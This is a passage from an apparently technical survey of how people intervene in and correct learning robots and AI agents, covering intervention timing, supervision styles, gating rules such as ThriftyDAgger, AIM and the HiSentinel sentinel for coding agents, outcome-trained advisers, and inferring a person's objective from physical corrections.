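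For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, combining timing and position identified the goal more accurately than using either alone. When the analysis also included the last 10%, the combination was less accurate than position alone. By then people usually grabbed the arm close to the right hole, so the position already revealed the goal.

The researchers also asked whether the robot could learn a finer constraint from timing: how precisely a block has to be placed to drop into its hole. They measured this with 100,000 simulated drops for each shape. Timing brought no improvement over using only the point where the person let go of the gripper. They suggest that timing might help in more complex tasks, where the end of a correction reveals less about the objective, but they did not test this.

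In a follow-up study, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) compared what can be learned from behaviour before and after an intervention. They used only corrections made in the first 90% of the movement, so that there was enough behaviour on both sides. This left 876 corrections, about a quarter of those recorded, which again suggests that people mostly waited until the arm had nearly finished.

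The researchers converted each correction into pairs of a better and a worse state, and trained a network to give the better one a higher value. There were four ways of forming the pairs:

- After the intervention, as a whole: the person's path is better than the rest of the robot's planned path.
- After the intervention, point by point: at each of 30 matching points, the person's path is better than the planned one.
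- Before the intervention, steady decline: each state is slightly worse than the one before it.
- Before the intervention, rise and fall: the states improve up to some peak, which the algorithm has to estimate, and then get worse.

Wang and Fitzgerald then tested how well the value functions could infer the right goal and predict how many seconds remained until the person would intervene. Goal inference was scored by the divergence between the inferred and correct distributions. The scores are averages from the runs used to choose the final settings, and lower is better in both columns.

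| Source of the pairs | Error in inferring the goal | Error in predicting the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| After, as a whole | 0.703 | 1.12 s |
| After, point by point | 0.073 | 1.18 s |
| Before, steady decline | 0.159 | 0.94 s |
| Before, rise and fall | 0.239 | 1.11 s |

Behaviour after the intervention was more useful for inferring the goal, provided that the comparison was detailed enough, while behaviour before it was more useful for predicting when people step in. Wang and Fitzgerald describe the two as complementary, and they combined the best version of each. The combined system did well on both tasks, which is convenient, but it was not significantly better than the best single source on either. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either kind of evidence improves what the other can do.

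When the researchers shuffled the values leading up to an intervention, predictions of the intervention got worse for most of the value functions, so the order of the values over time carried information. People may still have been reacting only to the current state, because shuffling also hides which value is the current one.

The combined system worked about equally well for people whose corrections it had not trained on, whereas a baseline adapted from MILE became significantly worse at inferring their goals. However, all of the value functions were trained with the correct goals as labels, which a robot in a home would not have. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't use the value functions to train a robot, so it is unknown whether doing so would reduce the need for later corrections.

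### Interruptions of coding agents

Coding agents offer much less information of this kind. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected for SWE-chat, users objected after a turn had finished about ten times as often as they interrupted one. One likely reason is that turns are short. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds and nine in ten took less than a minute and a half, which leaves little time to notice a problem and little to gain from stopping early. But one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more, and interrupting a turn that long could save a lot of work.

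When a user objects after the agent has stopped, the timing mostly reflects when the agent finished. It doesn't show which step made the user unhappy, so a learner has to rely on the words of the message. Users choose the moment only when they interrupt the agent, which happens in about one turn in 22.

An interruption doesn't always mean the agent made a mistake. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort the sessions by the user's behaviour. One category was "mind changers", users who changed the goal partway through. They accounted for 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0% of the others. The researchers also read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. Users had often ended these sessions with an interruption before the agent produced anything useful, so we can't tell from the log whether the agent would have succeeded.

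SWE-chat also gives a reason to be cautious about treating silence as approval. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, users kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could reflect better code or less scrutiny. An automatic security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, 0.15 when users wrote some of it, and 0.12 when they wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner finds only some kinds of flaw. But if a training method treated all the code that users kept as approved, it would reward these vulnerabilities too. Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code as they did in other sessions, so they were not simply passive.

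### Four styles of supervising a web agent

People also differ in how they supervise. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people to each complete 20 tasks with an agent that operates a web browser. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and participants chose the other ten. They could pause the agent at any time, take some steps themselves and hand back control. The resulting dataset, CowCorpus, contains 400 trajectories.

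Participants gave several reasons for stepping in. Some corrected an error or stopped the agent from repeating itself. Others helped with things the agent couldn't operate, such as complicated menus or tests meant to keep bots out. Some stopped the agent as a precaution, especially before a step they couldn't undo. Others realised only while watching that they had left out a preference, such as the brand of toothpaste they wanted. These agents had followed their instructions, so treating the intervention as a penalty would penalise them for lacking information they were never given.

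Guo and colleagues described each person by how often they intervened, how many steps they took, how late in the task they did so, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm then sorted the participants into four groups:

| Style | How often they intervened | When | Whether they handed back control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | – | – |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Usually late | Seldom |
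| Hands-on | Frequently | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | Consistently |

The boundaries between the styles are uncertain because the researchers chose the number of groups, and with 20 people the groups average only five members. But large differences between supervisors would affect every method in this section. A long silence from a hands-on user is some evidence that the agent is doing well, while the same silence from a hands-off user is hardly evidence of anything. A takeover user may step in long after the mistake.

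Guo and colleagues also trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user would intervene. They left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to learn from. The best model, a version of Gemma with 27 billion parameters, was right at 85.3% of the 251 test steps, but so was a rule that never predicted an intervention. The F1 score is more informative. It combines the two columns of the earlier table on timing models and is 1 for perfect predictions. The trained model scored 0.30 on interventions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger general-purpose model from 2025, scored 0.29 without training on the task. For the simulated robot arm, the figures for stalled progress give an F1 score of about 0.27. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the exact moment of an intervention was hard to predict in both.

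Training a smaller model separately for each style usually gave the best predictions for that style. The exception was the takeover group, whose data contained only 11 steps with an intervention. For those users, the model trained on hands-on users did better.

The researchers then built the predictions into the web agent, which asked for the user's input only when an intervention seemed likely. The 16 people who used the new version rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original 20 participants had rated the old one. The ratings covered six questions, including how much of the work users had to do themselves, how much in control they felt and whether the agent saved them time.

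Only four of the sixteen had used both versions, and nobody was randomly assigned to either, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the agent. The new version also asked for confirmation less often. Guo and colleagues did not test an agent that asked just as rarely but at random moments, so users may have appreciated being asked less, whether or not the agent chose the right moments.

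## Deciding when the agent should be interrupted or should ask for help

Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people tend to step in when an agent's progress stalls. That may not be the best moment, because a stalled robot may be about to free itself, while a coding agent that is progressing quickly may be about to delete the wrong folder. Designers therefore look for better rules for *gating*, which means deciding when the supervisor takes over or the agent asks for help.

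### Weighing the gain against the cost

Let $V_{\text{go}}(s)$ be the expected value of the outcome if the agent carries on from state $s$, and $V_{\text{help}}(s)$ the expected value if the supervisor steps in now. Let $c$ be the cost of the interruption. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, describe what this includes for a person: it breaks into other work, switching control takes time, and so does the correction itself. The supervisor should step in when

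$$V_{\text{help}}(s) - V_{\text{go}}(s) > c$$

Suppose that a working fix is worth 60 minutes of a programmer's time and an interruption costs 10 minutes.

- After step 6 of the ten-step example, the agent might have a 20% chance of success alone and 90% after the person's repair. The gain is 0.7 × 60 = 42 minutes, so the person should step in.
- In another run, the agent tries to open a file at the wrong path. The error message will probably put it right, so its chance of success is 85% alone and 90% with help. The gain is only 3 minutes, and the person should leave it alone.
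- In a third run, the agent is about to delete a folder. There is a 3% chance that the folder holds the only copy of data that would take 1,000 minutes to recreate. Stopping the agent avoids an expected loss of 30 minutes, so it is worthwhile even though 97 out of 100 such stops will turn out to be unnecessary. If a backup would restore the data in 20 minutes, the expected loss is 0.6 minutes and the agent should go ahead.

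The supervisor can also wait. Suppose an edit has a 40% chance of being wrong and the agent's next test will show whether it is. Stepping in now loses 10 minutes either way. Waiting loses 12 minutes if the edit is wrong, including 2 minutes of extra undoing, and nothing if it is right, for an average of 4.8 minutes. $V_{\text{go}}$ should therefore include the option of stepping in later. This option is worth very little before an action that nobody can undo.

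### An accurate warning can still do harm

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, apply a similar comparison to whole tasks. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails alone, $r$ the share of those failures that interventions turn into successes, and $d$ the share of successes that interventions spoil. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

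which is positive when $p > d/(r+d)$. If each task's interventions also cost $c$, as a fraction of the value of a success, the threshold rises to $(d+c)/(r+d)$.

The supervisor in the experiments was a small language model that predicted whether a run would fail. Given one failing and one successful example, it rated the failing one as more likely to fail about 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's history.

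On a set of questions that require combining several facts, these interventions lowered the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64.0% to at best 38.5%. Another agent, GLM-4.7, lost between 0 and 4 points with the same supervisor. The interventions helped only in ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed. In a pilot there with an 8-billion-parameter agent, $p$ was about 89%, $r$ 12% and $d$ 56%, which gives a threshold of 82% and a predicted gain of 4.5 points. The estimate of $d$ is rough because the pilot had only 50 tasks, with about five successes per run. On the full set of 202 games, the best variant raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%.

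Neither intervention gave the agent an alternative action, which may explain why $r$ was so low. Yang and colleagues also found that retries without a better next step hardly helped. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect prediction of failures would have added only 4 to 8 points.

### When the person decides

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed *HG-DAgger* for human drivers, because DAgger's random switching between driver and learner can make the steering feel delayed and lead people to overcorrect. In HG-DAgger, the driver takes over when they judge that the car has left the safe set of states, steers it back without interference, and then returns control.

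Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car with simulated obstacles. After an initial 10,000 labelled actions, the driver supplied up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Over the first 5,000 test samples, the resulting policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are too small to rank the three methods.

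Counting labelled actions also leaves out most of the effort, because the driver has to watch all the time. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise danger and react quickly enough.

The takeovers can, however, help identify which states are risky for the learner. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks as the policy and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. They set a threshold at the average uncertainty in the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, the car collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above this threshold as when it started below it.

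### When the robot asks

ThriftyDAgger gives the decision to the robot, so that one person can look after several. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

where $C$ is the number of takeovers per run, $L$ is the time lost in switching control, measured in steps, and $I$ is the number of actions the person takes each time. The robot asks for help if at least one of two conditions holds:

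$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta \qquad \text{or} \qquad 1 - Q_G(s,a) > \beta$$

Novelty is again the disagreement among several networks. $Q_G$ estimates the robot's discounted probability of reaching the goal, so the second condition measures risk. This condition covers places that are familiar but difficult, such as where a ring has to go over a peg. The robot takes back control only when its own action would be close to the person's and the risk has fallen below a stricter limit, which prevents rapid switching between the two.

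The designer chooses a budget, such as 1%, and sets each threshold so that 1% of the states visited so far exceed it. In a simulated ring-and-peg task, novelty led to requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. After training, the robot succeeded alone in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. When either the novelty or the risk condition was removed, it succeeded in 49.

The person's effort is harder to compare. In each successful training run, the person took over an average of 0.88 times and performed 43.6 actions with ThriftyDAgger, compared with 1.49 times and 20.3 actions with HG-DAgger. By the formula for $B$, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch counts as more than about 38 steps, though the formula ignores the time the person spends watching under HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger also gave the robot over twice as many human actions per run to learn from, so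 better timing may not be the reason for its higher score.

In a study of supervisors' effort, 10 participants each supervised three simulated robots at once and played a card-matching game between requests for help. With HG-DAgger, they had no time for the game because they had to watch the robots. The other two methods ask for help when the robot expects its action to differ from the person's, and LazyDAgger also makes each takeover last longer. The figures are averages per session.

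| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks the robots completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | – |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

ThriftyDAgger can still request help at the wrong times. Its thresholds come from a budget, which may not match how much help the robot needs, and an unfamiliar state isn't necessarily dangerous. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows a car whose networks agreed just as the vehicle ahead turned suddenly. A gate based on disagreement alone did not request help there, but it did on a curve the car could already handle.

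The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) decides when the learner should ask for help, using a score for each action that it learns from the supervisor's corrections. The training target is -1 for the supervisor's action and +1 for the learner's action in the same state if the two differ by more than a set amount. A second loss passes the scores back to earlier states, so the learner can ask before it makes the mistake. The learner asks when the score is above a threshold, which the designer sets so that about 5% of the learner's past states exceed it. As the learner's actions get closer to the supervisor's, fewer of them have a target of +1 and it asks less often.

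Cai and colleagues compared the gates on simulated driving and on a small maze of rooms. They allowed each method 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention, and counted every step of an HG-DAgger run toward this limit because the supervisor has to watch throughout.

| Gate | Steps the supervisor controlled, driving | Success, driving | Steps the supervisor controlled, maze | Success, maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
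| HG-DAgger | 900 | 61% | 200 | 20% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 2,000 | 58% | 2,000 | 42% |
| AIM | 1,900 | 82% | 400 | 63% |

The supervisor was a trained network in all of these runs, so the experiment did not measure human effort. AIM's advantage over HG-DAgger also depends on counting a step of watching as equal to a step of driving. Unlike the network, a person the robot calls away from other work would need time to understand the situation before responding.

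AIM also measures disagreement rather than harm. Suppose that a cautious supervisor follows a slow vehicle and the learner wants to overtake it. AIM scores the overtaking as a reason to ask for help even if it is safe. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, use this example to argue for a gate based on value. The supervisor, again a network, takes over when

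$$V_h(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q_h(s,a)] > \varepsilon$$

where $V_h$ and $Q_h$ are the returns to expect if the supervisor does all the later driving. This is the rule from the start of the section with $\varepsilon$ as the cost. The learner can overtake as long as the supervisor expects it to turn out well. Xue and colleagues prove that the return during this shared driving is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the supervisor's own. But the estimate can be too optimistic for a weaker learner, as with AggreVaTe's recorded costs.

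### Stopping a coding agent before it acts

A coding agent's errors can stay hidden until it may be too late to step in. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by agents using a command line. Half of the runs contained the decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign appeared only around step 16. "Beyond recovery" here means only that the agent did not recover by itself.

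A different group, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, therefore built a sentinel that checks each action after the agent proposes it and before the computer carries it out. The system, HiSentinel, chooses one of three responses:

- *Allow*: the action goes ahead.
- *Redirect*: the sentinel withholds the action and explains the problem, and the agent proposes another.
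- *Hard pause*: the run stops until a person supplies missing information, permission or a preference.

GPT-5.5 labelled the training examples under the researchers' guidelines, with access to what had happened after each action. The test for intervening was whether it would have made the agent more likely to complete the task, which is stricter than whether the action was imperfect. Human reviewers then checked 2,252 proposed interventions and rejected 25.3% of them, often because the agent was already correcting itself. The review focused on proposed interventions, so it was less likely to find harmful actions that GPT-5.5 had labelled "allow". Further examples of pauses came from SWE-chat sessions in which a coding agent had asked its user a question.

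At run time the sentinel can't see the future, so the researchers trained it with hindsight from a larger model:

1. A teacher model with 30 billion parameters reads the history, the proposed action and what happened next, and learns to predict whether an intervention was needed.
2. The sentinel, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, sees only the history and the proposed action. It learns to predict the three labels.
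3. The sentinel also learns to match the teacher's probabilities, but only where the teacher was right and seeing the future had made it more confident in the right answer.
4. A separate part of the sentinel learns to write the explanation or question.

The larger sentinel improved all three coding agents in the tests. SWE-bench Verified Mini has 50 tasks. The researchers used 100 tasks from Ask or Assume, which leave out details the agent needs, and had a model answer the agent's questions in place of a user.

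| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini, alone | With the sentinel | Ask or Assume, alone | With the sentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 30% | 44% | 23% | 33% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 20% | 30% | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 66% | 58% | 61% |

With Qwen3-Coder on the first benchmark, the sentinel intervened 242 times. The researchers classed 109 of these interventions as beneficial, 106 as neutral and 27 as harmful. The sentinel rescued 8 of the 35 tasks that the agent had failed alone ($r$ = 23%, in Vasudev and colleagues' terms) and spoiled 1 of the 15 it had solved ($d$ = 7%). At those rates, intervening improves the overall success rate if the agent alone fails more than 23% of tasks, and this agent failed 70%. A rival method, which commented on the agent's work every five steps, rescued one task and spoiled six, so it would help only if the agent failed more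 than 93% of tasks.

Hindsight appears to matter, because the agent solved only 36% of the tasks when the teacher could not see what happened later. That version raised fewer false alarms but missed more needed interventions. An agent can sometimes ignore a false alarm and carry on, but if an error is missed, the agent makes it.

The benchmark is small, though, and the results are fragile. When the researchers reused stored computations to save time, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18, even though a check of 896 identical inputs found that this shortcut changed whether the sentinel intervened in only three cases. The drop of four tasks is more than half of the sentinel's total gain of seven.

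### Training an adviser on outcomes

HiSentinel learns from a model's judgment about whether an intervention would have helped. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tested directly whether advice helped. Their critic, Caddie, is a 4-billion-parameter model that writes a short analysis of the agent's progress and advice on what to do next. To train it, they stop an agent at a random step and have the critic write 16 alternative critiques. The agent then continues from the same state once with each critique. If $\tau_i$ is the run that follows critique $i$, the reward for that critique is simply

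$$R_i = R(\tau_i)$$

which is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning makes the successful critiques more likely, while the agent itself stays the same. The method needs no labels for individual steps, but it does require an environment that the researchers can restore to an earlier state.

In the main tests, the agent could call the critic up to three times. Success rose from 21.6% to 46.9% on questions that required combining evidence from several passages, and from 23.8% to 49.7% in ALFWorld. With an untrained copy of the critic, success rose only to 23.3% on the questions and fell to 20.2% in ALFWorld.

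Letting the agent choose when to ask was not always the best schedule. Polezhaev and colleagues report several cases where advice at a fixed step did better, with one critique allowed per run:

| Agent and source of evidence | Fixed step | Success with advice at that step | Success when the agent chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied passages | 4 | 28.0% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, supplied passages, different critic | 5 | 30.5% | 28.9% |
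| Qwen3.8-27B, Wikipedia search | 4 | 25.9% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Wikipedia search, different critic | 3 | 25.7% | 20.9% |

Polezhaev and colleagues selected these cases because advice at a fixed step worked better in them, so the table doesn't show that fixed schedules are better in general. The right step is also hard to find. With one critic, the smaller agent succeeded in 17.8% of runs when the advice came at step 3, 30.9% at step 4 and 33.7% at step 5. A larger agent with the same critic did best at step 4. In an airline customer-service task, advice at step 2 could stop the agent from pursuing the wrong booking record, but by step 3 the agent might already have committed to that record. For the main tests, they let the agent ask for advice to avoid tuning the schedule for every task.

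Caddie therefore uses measured outcomes to learn what advice to give, but not when to give it. The same method of restarting from one state could also compare advice with no advice at each step, which would estimate the gain in the cost-benefit rule. Polezhaev and colleagues tried training the critic with a reward based on this kind of comparison, but it showed no clear advantage on 20 validation tasks, and they did not use it to learn when to give advice.

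### One intervention or several

The value of an intervention also depends on whether more help will follow. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, studied this in chess, with the usual roles reversed: an AI system corrects human players. If $\pi_H$ is the player's policy, the gain from replacing the player's move in position $s$ with move $a$ is

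$$\Delta(s,a) = Q_{\pi_H}(s,a) - V_{\pi_H}(s)$$

Both values assume that the player makes all later moves alone. If the system can intervene only once, the best choice is the position and move with the largest gain. That move may differ from the one a chess engine would choose, because the engine assumes perfect play afterwards.

If the system can intervene again, $Q_{\pi_H}$ no longer describes what will happen. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of winning. At move 20, the system could start an attack that wins only if the player finds a difficult follow-up at move 30, which they do 20% of the time. Or it could wait and improve the player's choice at move 30, which raises the chance of winning to 70%. If the system can intervene only once, the best moment is move 30, and intervening at move 20 would lower the player's chance of winning. If it can intervene twice, it can start the attack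 at move 20 and supply the follow-up at move 30, which wins almost every time.

Finding the best plan for several interventions is difficult because the value of each depends on all the later ones. Narayanan and colleagues approximate the best plan by keeping the formula for a single intervention and intervening whenever the gain exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer interventions.

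They tested this with a model of human play trained on 256 million positions. For simulated weak players (rated 800), their method beat the engine's recommendations when the system chose up to half of the moves. For strong players (rated 2400), it did so only when the system chose up to about 5% of them. When the system helped more often than that, the engine's recommendations were better because the system was there to follow them up.

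In one study, 20 human players completed 600 games from positions in which the system had made at most one move for them. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the moves chosen for human play than after the engine's moves. The strongest players did about equally well with both. The researchers had picked positions where they expected a difference of at least 20 percentage points, so the benefit in ordinary games would be much smaller.

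The same reasoning applies when a person supervises an agent. Someone who will stay and help can steer a coding agent towards an ambitious redesign, while someone about to leave should choose a fix that the agent can finish alone. If the supervisor can intervene only a few times, intervening now leaves fewer chances later, and $c$ should include that loss.

### Early or late

Even a well-timed interruption can be bad for training. If the person had stopped the coding agent at step 3, nobody would have had to undo steps 4 to 6, but the record would contain no example of the agent building on a wrong edit or of how to recover from that. A later intervention gives the learner examples of where its errors lead, but allows them to do more damage.

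*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) describes the timing with a simple model. The supervisor steps in when the learner's errors over the last $w$ steps add up to more than a threshold:

$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} e_i > \alpha$$

$\alpha$ is low for an attentive supervisor and high for a distracted one, who reacts only to serious errors or not at all. A high $\alpha$ exposes more of the learner's mistakes but leaves less time to prevent an accident.

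The evidence that intervening late helps training is limited. Lauffer and colleagues' coding agent learned only slightly more from later handovers. The recoveries that Hu and colleagues found so useful also happen only after something has gone wrong, but an agent might learn less from a late rescue that doesn't include a deliberate retreat.

During training, one could add a term $\ell$ to the rule for what the learner would gain from seeing more of its own error:

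$$V_{\text{help}}(s) - V_{\text{go}}(s) > c + \ell$$

This makes the supervisor more patient with a new kind of mistake than with one the learner has seen many times. It has little effect before an irreversible action, because the possible damage outweighs any reasonable value of $\ell$.

The conflict is weaker when the designer can copy the environment. A sentinel could block a doubtful edit in the real project and let the agent try it in a copy, where a supervisor can correct the agent once the consequences appear. Robots can make some mistakes in simulation, and Hu and colleagues mention that operators could stage failures. Staged failures are safer, but they may differ from the ones the learner would have produced.

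## What a partial correction says about the person's objective

A person who pushes a robot arm lower usually wants more than a lower arm at that moment. They may worry that the mug will break if it slips, and they would want the robot to carry the next mug low as well. To generalise in this way, the robot needs an estimate of the person's objective. A correction is incomplete evidence of that objective, for three separate reasons:

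- The person may correct only some steps. Someone who pushes the arm down halfway to the table has not approved the rest of the path.
- The person may change only some features of the behaviour. They lower the mug but leave its tilt alone, perhaps because they like it or perhaps because they have only one free hand. A push can also change features by accident.
- The result may be better than before without being ideal. People stop pushing when the arm is low enough to live with.

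### An inequality between two trajectories

As before, Losey and colleagues treat the person's reward as a weighted sum of features. Without the effort term, the reward for a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau;\theta) = \theta \cdot \Phi(\tau)$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ adds up the features along the path. Let $\tau_r$ be the path that the robot had planned and $\tau_h$ the corrected one. If the person improved the path, then

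$$\theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\tau_h) - \Phi(\tau_r)\big) > 0$$

The correction supports nothing stronger than this. Take the arm that carries a mug from a cabinet to a table, and describe each path by two numbers between 0 and 1, its closeness to the table and its closeness to the person. Suppose that the planned path scores (0.2, 0.3) and the corrected path scores (0.5, 0.4). The person meant to lower the arm, but they also pulled it slightly towards themselves. The inequality becomes

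$$0.3\,\theta_{\text{table}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{person}} > 0$$

Weights of (0.5, 0) satisfy the condition and describe a person who wants the mug low and doesn't mind how close it comes. Weights of (0.5, -1), for a person who dislikes having hot coffee nearby, and (0, 1), for someone who only wants the mug within reach, also satisfy it.

A full demonstration, if the person gave it perfectly, would support a much stronger conclusion: no other available path is better. Suppose that the robot could also have followed a path that scores (0.8, 0.4), which is lower still and no closer to the person. If the corrected path were ideal, then

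$$0.5\,\theta_{\text{table}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{person}} \ge 0.8\,\theta_{\text{table}} + 0.4\,\theta_{\text{person}}$$

This holds only if $\theta_{\text{table}}$ is zero or negative. The robot would conclude from a downward push that the person doesn't want the mug low. It would also treat everything the person left alone, such as the tilt, as exactly right. Methods that learn from demonstrations usually allow for some human error, which weakens these conclusions, but they can still underestimate how much lower the person wants the mug.

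Losey and colleagues therefore assume that people weigh improvement against effort:

$$P(\tau_h \mid \tau_r; \theta) \propto \exp\big(R(\tau_h;\theta) - \lambda \lVert \tau_h - \tau_r \rVert^2\big)$$

The second term grows as the corrected path moves away from the planned one, so a reasonable person stops before the path is ideal.

The robot also has to infer $\tau_h$, because a push lasts only a moment and the person never shows the rest of the path. Losey and colleagues bend the planned path smoothly around the point of the push and keep its start and end fixed. The designer chooses how far the bend spreads, and this choice partly determines what the robot learns about steps the person never touched.

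### Updating all the weights or only one

To turn the inequality into a learning rule, Losey and colleagues look for weights that separate the two paths as much as possible without moving far from the current estimate $\hat\theta$. With some approximations, this gives

$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \eta\,\big(\Phi(\tau_h) - \Phi(\tau_r)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Every feature that has a higher value on the corrected path gains weight. The robot then plans a new path with the new weights while the task is still going on. If the person has pushed it closer to one table, it will also stay closer to a second table that it passes later.

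In the mug example, with starting weights of zero and $\eta = 1$, the new weights are (0.3, 0.1). The robot carries the mug lower, as the person wanted. But the new weights also favor paths close to the person, who may have to push the robot away again.

To fix this, the researchers assume that each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight, which gives (0.3, 0). The table compares the two rules on this push and two others.

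| What the person meant | What happened | Change in closeness to table, person | All-features update | One-at-a-time update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower, slightly closer to the person | +0.3, +0.1 | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.3, 0) |
| Lower and further away | Lower and further away | +0.3, -0.2 | (0.3, -0.2) | (0.3, 0) |
| Lower | Slightly lower, much closer to the person | +0.1, +0.3 | (0.1, 0.3) | (0, 0.3) |

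When the person means to make two changes at once, the one-at-a-time rule discards one of them and the person has to push again. When an accidental change is larger than the intended one, the robot learns only the accidental change. The sizes of the changes are comparable only if the features have similar scales, so Losey and colleagues normalise the features first.

Ideally, the robot would calculate how its best path changes when one weight changes, and compare the push with that change. This takes too long while someone is holding the arm, so the researchers simplify the rule further by assuming that each weight mainly affects its own feature. The assumption is poor if, for example, the person is sitting at the table and every lower path also brings the mug closer to them.

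Losey and colleagues first compared the rules in a simulation much like the mug example. The simulated person wanted the mug closer to the table and did not care how close it came to them, but their corrections were noisy and tended to pull it towards their body. On average, the person had to correct the robot during 5.24 timesteps with the all-features rule and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time rule. When the person's corrections were perfect, the two rules performed identically.

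### Two user studies

The researchers then ran two studies with a real robot arm. The first tested whether learning from pushes helps at all. Ten people supervised an arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Only one weight was wrong in each task, so the two update rules were equivalent. People spent less time and used less force correcting the learning robot than a conventional one, which returns to its plan after each push. Learning also brought the task feature closer to its target. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 and the conventional robot's at 1.7. They did not find the learning robot more predictable.

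The second study compared the update rules with 12 people. In one task, the arm carried a cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The one-at-a-time rule did better in the second task, even though the person had two features to correct. The final weights were closer to the correct ones, and so were the cup's height and angle on the robot's learned path. The rule lets the person change a different feature at each timestep, so they can correct the height and the angle in turn.

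When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time rule protected the cup's angle, which was already correct, but left the learned height further from its target than the all-features rule did. In both tasks, the one-at-a-time rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. It did not significantly reduce the time they spent or the force they applied.

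The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using and how it worked, which may have encouraged them to separate their pushes and may have influenced their ratings. In both studies, participants saw the desired path before they began, so the results show how well people can convey an objective that someone else has given them. At home, people's preferences may be less definite and may involve more than two or three features.

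### Pushes that make sense only together

Both update rules treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this fails. Two robot arms are carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person wants them to move it to the other side and keep its shape so that nothing falls out or gets crushed, but can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag. The second push moves the other arm and restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone will conclude that the shape doesn't matter.

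Their method scores the whole sequence. For $K$ pushes $u_1, \ldots, u_K$, which produce the successive paths $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_K$, the score under an objective $\theta$ is

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \rho^{K-i} R(\tau_i;\theta) - c \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert u_i \rVert^2$$

The first sum rewards the intermediate paths as well as the final one, because people are unlikely to crush the bag on the way to a good result. The constant $\rho$ sets how much the earlier paths count, and $c$ is the cost of effort. The robot then compares this score with $D^*(\theta)$, the best score that anyone with objective $\theta$ could have achieved with $K$ pushes:

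$$P(\theta \mid u_1, \ldots, u_K) \propto P(\theta)\, e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$$

Suppose the robot considers two objectives equally likely at first: one that includes the bag's shape and one that ignores it. After the first push, the score might fall short of the best possible by 1.0 under the objective that includes the shape and by 0.2 under the one that ignores it. The probability that the person cares about the shape then drops to 31%. After the second push, the shortfalls might be 0.5 and 2.5. Someone who didn't care about the shape would have had no reason to use a push to restore it, so the probability rises to 88%.

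The best score is hard to calculate because the robot has to consider when to push and how. Li and colleagues sample the times at random, optimise the pushes for each sample, and store the results before the task starts. This limits the robot to a list of candidate objectives prepared in advance.

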